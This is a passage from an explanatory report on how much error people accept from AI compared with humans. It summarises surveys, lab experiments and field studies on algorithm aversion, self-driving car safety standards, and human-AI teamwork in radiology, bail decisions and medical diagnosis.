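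The same dermatologists were less demanding about a program for non-specialists who screen people for melanoma. The share who wanted it to be at least as good as the best dermatologist fell from 52% to 38%. They may have been considering the alternative, which is often a non-specialist working without the program or no screening at all.

The double standard almost disappeared in one survey. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter about the scans that guide treatment for macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina. Participants ranked 13 imaginary services that differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), how quickly results arrived, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether a second human or AI checked it.

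The 181 people who finished the ranking had, on average, almost no preference between a human and an AI as the first reader. They cared most about the error rate and having a second reader. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% raised a service's average score by about 1.8 points, while adding an AI check raised it by 2.4 and a human check by 2.6. People chose whether to take part, and another 193 started the survey but didn't finish it, so those who finished may not be typical patients. Many participants also wrote comments asking for a human to make the final decision.

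The format of the question probably explains part of the difference from the Swedish survey. Survey respondents can say that AI should miss nobody without giving anything up, whereas people ranking whole services have to accept lower accuracy or a slower service to get a human reader. Few of the macular patients seem to have thought that worthwhile.

### Passengers and drivers

Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, according to *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis. A random half judged whether various road death rates would be acceptable for human-driven cars, and the rest did the same for self-driving cars. The researchers concluded from the comparison that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

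That ratio compares two levels of risk that people said they would accept, both far below the real one. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate 350 times lower than the current global rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people. If they would accept four to five times as much risk from human drivers, that is still 70 to 90 times lower than the current rate. By their own answers, most of them should refuse to travel by road. The researchers propose that self-driving cars should prevent 75–80% of current deaths, but this applies the ratio to a level of human risk that respondents had rejected. The survey is evidence that people want machines to be safer than human drivers, but it is weaker evidence of how much safer.

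*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in total. The first used a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver whose safety record they could see. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, the level at which RAND's simulation favoured putting the cars on sale. RAND's projected savings in lives would shrink if most people refused to use the cars.

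Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Psychologists use the term "better-than-average effect" for people's tendency to rate themselves above average.

Many of the participants could be right on this measure, because most drivers are safer than average if a few terrible ones cause most of the accidents. The scale also had no setting for people who thought they were worse than average. In the second study, Shariff and colleagues therefore asked 896 Americans to rank themselves against other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. The group as a whole can't be right, because only half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

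In both studies, people who thought they drove more safely wanted self-driving cars to be safer. That would be reasonable for someone who was a very safe driver, and it suggests that correcting people's opinion of their own driving would make them less demanding. The third study tested this with 1,925 people online. The half who first read about the better-than-average effect ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They were also less demanding of human taxi drivers, but their standard for self-driving cars was almost the same. Overrating one's own driving is therefore associated with a stricter standard for self-driving cars but may not cause it.

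The third study also shows how much of this strictness is specific to machines. On average, participants wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%, though people take taxis every day without knowing anything about the driver's record. A passenger satisfied with a median driver would have said 50%. Of the 29 points between that and the self-driving taxi's 79%, 18 apply to human drivers too and 11 are specific to machines.

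Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that people's behavior when self-driving cars arrive could differ substantially from their survey answers. Some people want to try the technology whatever its safety record. In the second study, 19 participants would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the least safe 1% of drivers, while only one would ride with a human driver that unsafe.

### How people react to a machine's mistakes

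The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion put money at stake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran the first of their five studies with 361 people in a university laboratory:

1. Each participant plays an admissions officer, who has to predict how well real business students did from eight facts, such as their test scores and the quality of their essays. A statistical model uses the same data.
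2. The researchers divide the participants at random into four groups. One group predicts the results of 15 students and sees how each one actually did. Another sees the model's predictions and the true results. A third makes its own predictions and sees the model's as well. The last skips this stage.
3. Everyone then chooses whether their own predictions or the model's will determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earns $1.

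People would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. People who had seen both the model and themselves perform were among the least likely to choose it, though most of them had seen it do better. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not discourage them from relying on themselves in the same way. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen neither perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. People's confidence in themselves differed much less, at 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, and that difference could have been chance.

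Other versions of the experiment produced the same result. In two of the studies, people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another, people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and were again less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform. Overall, people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, so someone whose own job is at stake may be harder to persuade.

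It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, because they had started with far too much. Before seeing any predictions of airline traffic, participants expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 state rankings exactly right, but it got six. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own still expected it to get more right than they would, about 16 against nine. Their choices are harder to justify. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. Loss of confidence therefore explains only part of the aversion. In this task, aversion meant that fewer people chose the model, though many still did.

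In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers later reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its answers, even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In their basic experiment, a participant makes an estimate, receives some advice and then makes a final estimate. Everyone gets the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measure how far each person moves towards it:

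weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds and could revise their guess. Someone who changed their guess from 150 to 156 would have moved 46% of the way to the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The difference was similar for predicting the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and for predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When another group had to choose between an algorithm's advice and another participant's, 39 out of 52 chose the algorithm's. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and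 on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

These results are largely compatible with the ones on aversion. Nobody in Logg's experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's control groups hadn't either, and that they also chose the model more often than the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one make a mistake. Their opinion after seeing mistakes probably matters more for a hospital or a taxi company, because almost any machine in regular use will make visible ones.

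The human advice in Logg's experiments came from ordinary participants, such as strangers guessing a man's weight, so the experiments don't show that patients would choose a machine over a medical specialist. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between it and their own judgment. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Doctors given an accurate program may therefore use it less than their patients would.

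Other researchers also doubt that people dislike algorithms by default. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm were about equally divided across a range of settings. Many switched to the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. In three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, with 841 people in total, Schaap and Bosse (2025, *Beyond algorithm aversion*) found little sign of a general aversion. People weighed how good the outcome would be against how much control they would keep, and the balance depended on the kind of decision.

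### Familiar methods and obvious mistakes

People may judge a machine harshly because it is new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this in two studies with 1,199 people. In the first, participants read about a college whose usual method of screening applicants was either human officers or an algorithm. The story described this method as ten years old, used by 85% of comparable organisations and essential to the college's work. Participants then read about a test in which either the usual method or the other one had to find 30 students who would fail to graduate, and missed 16 of them. The second study used a similar story about a factory checking loudspeakers for faults.

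When humans were the usual method, participants rated the algorithm's failure at the college 5.0 on a six-point scale of seriousness and the humans' identical failure 4.2. When the algorithm was the usual method, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6, so the gap shrank by more than half. Participants also said whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future. The table gives the share who recommended the side that had just made the errors:

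| Who made the errors | Humans are the usual method | Algorithm is the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, college admissions | 55% | 18% |
| Algorithm, college admissions | 11% | 19% |
| Humans, loudspeaker checks | 48% | 7% |
| Algorithm, loudspeaker checks | 6% | 31% |

Tariq and colleagues conclude that calling the algorithm the usual method can completely offset the bias against it. That is true in the right-hand column, where the humans are the newcomers. But established humans still do better than an established algorithm. After errors at the college, the humans keep 55% of people's support and the algorithm keeps 19%. For loudspeakers, the figures are 48% and 31%. Familiarity helps a machine a great deal, but people still seem to forgive an established human more easily.

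The preference for the usual method isn't necessarily irrational. Ten years of use by most of an industry is some evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is costly. The story gave participants both reasons to keep it. The studies also used imaginary cases, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

How much machine error people accept also depends on the kind of mistake. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even a person with little expertise can confidently recognise. Such mistakes put people off an algorithm more than errors that were just as large but harder to spot, both when a model made numerical estimates and when a large language model solved reasoning problems. In both of these experiments, people also avoided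 another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study of algorithm aversion, and their results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there.

When a person or a machine makes an absurd mistake, it is sensible to wonder what else they get wrong. But when someone reviews the machine's output, obvious mistakes may be less dangerous than subtle ones, because the reviewer can catch them. Suppose two programs each make ten errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer notices nine of the first program's errors but only two of the second's. People who had watched both would probably trust the second program more, even though it leaves eight errors uncorrected and the first leaves only one.

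### Bias and defensible reasons

Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, help explain why people want machines to make fewer errors. They interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists as part of a trial. The women regarded any missed cancer as devastating, but were much more willing to accept one from a radiologist, because humans make mistakes. Most thought health care technology shouldn't make mistakes at all. The researchers had invited 63 women, and those who agreed had a lot of trust in the health service, so their views may not be typical.

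A missed cancer does the patient the same harm whether a radiologist or a machine misses it. The fact that people make mistakes is therefore a poor reason to choose a radiologist over a more accurate machine, though it is a good reason not to blame her when she is tired.

Two of the women gave a stronger reason. They feared that an AI's mistakes would be systematic and therefore catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. Shared errors like these can justify requiring a lower measured error rate from AI than from humans. If the staff in Copenhagen had the same fear, part of the gap between their 6.8% and 11.3% was a safety margin. Their poll collected only the two numbers, so it doesn't show whether they did.

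Dietvorst's experiments are the clearest evidence of bias because few reasons like this could apply to them. Only the participant stood to lose anything, and the question of whom to sue didn't arise. Participants did say they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A machine often can't learn on the job. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical AI is usually "locked", so it reads the same X-ray the same way on its hundredth day as on its first. But Dietvorst's participants got no feedback during the ten rounds that counted, so they couldn't learn either. Outside the laboratory, Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas.

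Shariff and colleagues describe another reaction that is hard to defend, betrayal aversion, in which people react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them. Koehler and Gershoff found that people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. On expected loss, that choice makes sense only for someone who thinks harm from the vaccine is more than 100 times as bad as being left unprotected. People could react the same way when a car advertised as saving lives kills someone.

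Caution about a machine with no track record is easier to defend, but it should fade as evidence accumulates. A hospital that has watched a program read 50,000 scans has much less reason to ask for a wide margin than one about to install it.

### What people say and what they use

People already use AI that they say they don't trust. Only 24.6% of the Australian dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer, but 43% had used it for clinical purposes, and 12% did so regularly. In an earlier survey, only 14% had ever used AI, and 63% wanted a diagnostic aid to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. By the later survey, the share who wanted this had fallen to 52%. Using AI may have made dermatologists less demanding, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

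In Sweden, just over seven in ten of the physicians surveyed had tried chat-based AI tools, according to the University of Gothenburg, but few used them for clinical decisions. About one in ten members of the public had used AI for health advice. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* also cites figures from Britain and the United States. A quarter of British general practitioners said in 2025 that they used generative AI tools not designed for medicine, up from a fifth a year earlier, and 17% of Americans said they asked such tools about their health at least once a month. These people used the tools without waiting for proof that they could catch 95 emergencies in 100. But people who try a tool may not rely on it, and a doctor may use a chatbot only where a mistake would be easy to spot.

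People's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what they do. Schaap and Bosse cite research in which people's preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used it. The women in Stockholm said they would keep attending screening if AI became part of it. Several assumed that experts had checked the program, and one said that if the hospital had chosen it, it must be effective and accurate. If a regulator set the error baseline by asking the public, the answers would depend partly on people's trust that the regulator had already checked the program.

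The surveys are more useful for predicting whether people will use a machine and for learning how they weigh one kind of error against another. Patients know better than engineers how they would feel about a needless recall or a missed tumour, but most can't know what error rate a program could achieve. The interviewers in Stockholm explained, without giving numbers, that a more sensitive setting would find more cancers but also call back more healthy women, and the women clearly preferred it. The Swedish questionnaire used numbers but let people ask for fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once, so the answers don't show how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss. A better survey would put to patients the question that Vickers and colleagues put to doctors, and ask how many healthy women they would call back to find one more cancer.

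## Experiments in which people and machines decide together

When patients with macular disease ranked eye services, many added comments asking for a human to make the final decision. Hospitals and courts already mostly use AI to advise a doctor or judge, who then decides. Patients and defendants therefore face the error rate of the human and machine together, which can differ a great deal from that of either alone.

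The claim that people and machines work well together can mean that the pair does better than the person alone, or that it does better than either the person or the machine alone, which is harder to achieve. The first is a good reason to give a machine to someone who has to make the decision anyway, for instance because the law requires human oversight. Only the second is a reason, on grounds of accuracy, to keep a person involved when the machine could decide by itself.

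### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested both claims in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted their 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive figure means the pair did better.

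| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
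| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, human-machine pairs beat unaided people by a good margin but did worse than the stronger partner working alone. The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court.

Two of the experiments show what can go right and wrong. They had the same design and an AI with the same accuracy.

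| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The difference probably comes from how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If people and the AI made their errors independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would be right in 69% of those cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in only about 60% of those cases, so they would have done better by always following the AI. On the same assumption, people picked the right answer in about 86% of such cases with the birds, compared with about 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

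Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems plausible, because someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding whether the AI has misjudged one. It would also explain why showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs because their baseline is the higher of two scores, which luck inflates, as it does *TasteVal*'s best human attempt. This could explain a small loss, but hardly one of 0.54.

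A bigger limitation is that the experiments stop in June 2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks. If the old pattern still holds, more pairs will do worse than the AI alone.

### Whether people can learn to use advice

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (first posted December 2025, revised August 2026), a reanalysis of the 74 papers, Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that this makes pairs look worse than they need to be.

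Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Measured against the better partner, pairs scored +0.12 on average with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though either figure could be chance. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Pairs then averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make bad advice more persuasive unless people can find out how often the advice is wrong.

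None of the experiments gave feedback to a random half of its participants, so something else about the ten papers could be responsible. The +0.30 also comes from just 24 results. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies and found that people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals. This brings a pair up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn when it is wrong.

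Doctors and judges often never learn whether they were right, so workplaces may offer less feedback than the experiments in these ten papers did. For such jobs, the experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better machine

Many of the participants in this research were students or online workers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 real patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

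- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray and the patient's clinical history
- the X-ray and an AI program's estimate of the probability of each condition
- the X-ray, the history and the AI's estimates

The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In one part of the experiment they read the same X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw the histories as well as the images.

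The program saw only the images but scored 0.85 for discrimination, where 1 is perfect, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. Its advice did not improve their performance on average, even though their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the program's and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. The clinical history, however, brought the radiologists' answers 4% closer to the specialists'.

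Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Advice improved accuracy when the program gave a very low probability that anything was wrong, and reduced it when the program gave an intermediate probability. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure but made confident ones less accurate. More information would never lower the average accuracy of someone who used all of it correctly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes when combining the program's estimates with their own.

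Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of those mistakes. The one that fitted best has this form, where odds are the chance that the patient is ill divided by the chance that the patient is well:

new odds = (odds before the advice)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its estimate is among ill patients than well ones. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's estimate added to what she already knew. The radiologists had a *d* of 0.88 and a *b* of 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

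### A worked example of double counting

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a lung disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A certain shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in ill patients as in well ones. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A program that detects only the same shadow also gives 25%. This tells her nothing new, so her estimate should stay at 25%. But if she treats the program's estimate as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 9, and raise her estimate to 50%.

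The radiologists' decisions in the experiment implied that they considered a miss about twice as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist who weighs the two errors this way should recommend follow-up when the risk is above one in three. If she puts the risk at 25%, she should send all 100 patients home, which results in 25 misses and a loss of 50, counting each false alarm as 1. If she puts it at 50%, she recommends follow-up for all of them, which results in 75 false alarms and a loss of 75. Receiving the program's estimate therefore increased her expected loss by half, even though the estimate was perfectly accurate.

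Giving the program too little weight limits this damage. If *b* is 0.26 and, for simplicity, *d* is 1, she would multiply the odds by about 1.33 instead of 3 and reach a probability of 31%. That is still too high, but low enough for her to make the right decision. The same habit does harm when the program's output reflects new evidence. If that evidence strongly suggests the patient is well, enough to cut the odds to a tenth, her probability should fall from 25% to about 3%, but with the low weight it falls only to about 15%.

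This matches the experimental results. When the program's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who didn't, although someone combining the evidence correctly would have gone lower. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in about 22% of readings, a person who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction.

Accuracy here means agreement with five specialists, but the results were similar with other reference standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists' verdict was clear. The program dates from 2019, and radiologists might treat a newer one differently. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people also gave an AI's advice too little weight.

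About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's advice, but neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones would. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

Dividing the patients between the program and radiologists works better. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray, given the program's estimate, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a miss. They found that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. For one of the conditions, a cloudy area in the lungs, the program should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without the program's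 help.

### Advice in daily use

An experiment can't show how radiologists behave after using a program for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in one hospital system as it introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some rejected about half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

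The fall could mean that radiologists had learned how good the program was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would make careful checking harder. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many things affect whether a patient with a suspected clot dies, so a modest rise in missed clots might not show up in the death rate. Whichever explanation is right, a pair's error rate at launch may be out of date two years later, even if nobody has altered the program.

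People who follow an AI's advice too readily can do worse than they would alone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if cells of one colour outnumbered those of the other. People could do this well without help, but the AI that advised some of them made systematic errors. In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had the AI's advice made more errors than those who worked alone. A warning about AI errors reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

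These participants were better than the AI at the hard part of the task. In the meta-analysis, pairs usually did well when the person was better than the AI, but these participants' results show that being better doesn't guarantee that a person will catch the machine's errors. Vicente and Matute also found that people were less likely to follow an AI's bad advice when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time.

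### Doctors with language models

Doctors can ask a language model questions and argue with it, whereas radiology programs give them a probability. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that tested whether this helped 50 physicians trained in family, internal or emergency medicine, about half of them still residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use a language model as well as their usual reference tools. Graders marked each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

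Physicians who used the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also spent less time per case, 519 seconds rather than 565, but that could be chance too. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, while physicians who used it scored only about two points higher.

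The trial gave physicians access to the model but didn't require them to follow it or train them to use it well. Fifty participants were too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The comparison with the model alone used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, which a physician at a bedside has to do first.

The technology used in the trial is now outdated. Better models could help doctors more, since even a doctor who accepts advice uncritically gains from better advice. They could also widen the gap between a doctor working with the model and the model alone, if doctors still overrule it as often. Only a trial with current models can show which effect is larger.

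### Judges who override a risk score

Dawes's advice to defer to a better rule depended on experts being bad at choosing when to override it, and there is now evidence on this from American courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. Their data ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organisation.

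When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative events.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports, for example, that the better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The better judges recognised what Meehl called a broken leg, a fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction, while the weaker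 ones acted on facts that didn't justify it. These patterns are tentative because the study covered only 62 judges.

A court might want to let only the best judges override the algorithm. But it would have to identify them from past decisions, and because only one judge in ten does well, some who look good would just have been lucky.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation and the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about the person's age and criminal history.

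Randomisation helps with the selective labels problem, because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Without the score, the judge requires cash bail from 250, and 200 of the people released on a signature offend. With the score, the figures are 260 and 190. Ten fewer misses means that ten more would-be offenders got cash bail. They account for all ten of the additional bail decisions, so the number of needless ones has stayed the same, and the total number of errors has fallen by ten. In general:

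change in errors = 2 × change in misses + change in the number given cash bail

This works only if the score affects people's behaviour through the judge's decision alone. It also gives only the difference between two error rates, not the rates themselves.

In the real trial, the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. It also changed the judge's decisions little, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail on about 25% of people in both groups, while the score recommended it for about 36%.

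Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended. A language model also did worse than the judge. These comparisons treat requiring cash bail needlessly and failing to require it from someone who would offend as equally bad. Someone who thought the second error was much worse would judge a harsh score more favorably.

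Kleinberg and colleagues' program did much better than New York's judges, and most judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm. The result in Wisconsin may differ partly because the recommendation there comes from a formula that combines risk scores with local policy, such as how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. A score could rank defendants well and still lead to poor recommendations because the threshold is too low. Anyone reporting an error rate for "the algorithm" therefore has to specify whether it refers to the ranking or the recommendation.

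Other evidence from courts also suggests small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which algorithmic advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. They also cite research on sentencing in Virginia, where the influence of the recommendations declined over time. In contrast, the radiologists who read scans for lung clots agreed with their program more over time. A regulator therefore can't assume that people will gradually come to follow a machine or to ignore it.

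### Combining separate answers

People and machines do much better together when neither sees the other's answer first. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made for 2,133 written cases on an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the answers as follows:

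1. Each physician gives one diagnosis or a ranked list, and each model gives a ranked list of five.
2. Software matches the answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that two names for one disease count as the same diagnosis.
3. A diagnosis gets 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The points count for more if the source was accurate on a separate set of cases.
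4. The diagnosis with the most points comes first in the combined list.

Suppose a physician and two models have equal weight. The physician ranks pneumonia first, one model ranks heart failure first, and the other ranks bronchitis first. All three rank a lung clot second. If first place earns 1 point and second place earns half a point, the clot gets 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets 1. The clot becomes the group's first choice even though none of the three ranked it first.

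Groups that included both physicians and models beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding a single physician to the models also improved their answers, even though the five models together did better than 85% of physicians.

The physicians helped because they made different errors from the models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had included it, usually in first place. The models also listed the correct diagnosis in many of the cases where physicians had missed it.

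A simpler example shows why different errors matter. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and two doctors are each right on 80%, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right 92.8% of the time, because the two doctors can outvote the machine when it is wrong. If both doctors had seen the machine's answer first, they would tend to repeat its errors and the advantage would shrink. With only one doctor and plain yes-or-no answers, voting can't help, because the best policy would be to side with the machine whenever the two disagreed. To improve on the machine's answers, the doctor would have to supply something more, such as how confident she is or a second choice.

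This procedure differs from letting a doctor overrule a machine in two ways. The doctor answers without seeing the machine's estimate, so the combination doesn't count the machine's evidence twice. And the weights come from past accuracy, whereas a doctor with the final word decides in each case how much weight to give the machine's estimate. The radiologist experiment lets us compare the two arrangements with the same people and the same program. The researchers used a formula to combine the program's estimates with what radiologists had reported without seeing them, and the combination scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the program alone. The radiologists gained nothing on average when they did the combining themselves.

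The formula has its own problems. Radiologists who knew that a formula would adjust their answers might start to exaggerate them, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Combining answers also saves no labour, since the doctor still has to study every case, and the best results in Zöller and colleagues needed several doctors. The models in that study are now old, and adding physicians helped the weakest models most, so a physician would probably add less to the best current ones. How much less depends on whether physicians would make the same errors that current models still make.

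### Measuring the person, the machine and the pair

The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel reviews and the birds, but the person and AI together scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds. A regulator therefore can't work out a pair's error rate from the machine's alone, and knowing the person's error rate as well gives only a rough idea. The success of AI-supported mammography is no evidence that a judge with a risk score will do well. Each pairing needs its own test, with the staff who will use the machine and the workload they will have.

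The machine's own error rate is still necessary. It shows whether the person is adding anything, and it is roughly the error rate patients will face if staff come to accept nearly every answer. The person's error rate without the machine shows whether the new arrangement improves on the old one, and what error rate to expect when the software fails. To predict the error rate during a failure, the figure needs updating, because doctors may have lost skill by relying on the program.

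Each of the three rates should be split into misses and false alarms. A doctor who checks only the cases a machine flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses, and the reverse is true if she checks only the cases it clears. The two arrangements could produce the same total number of errors but very different harm to patients.

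## Clinical trials with fixed targets and permitted margins

Before a clinical trial tests a human-machine pair on real patients, its designers have to turn an error baseline into a pass mark. They can set a fixed target for the machine to meet, such as a sensitivity of 85%. Or they can run the existing service alongside the new one and set a non-inferiority margin, which limits how much worse the new service may be.

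### The Swedish mammography trial

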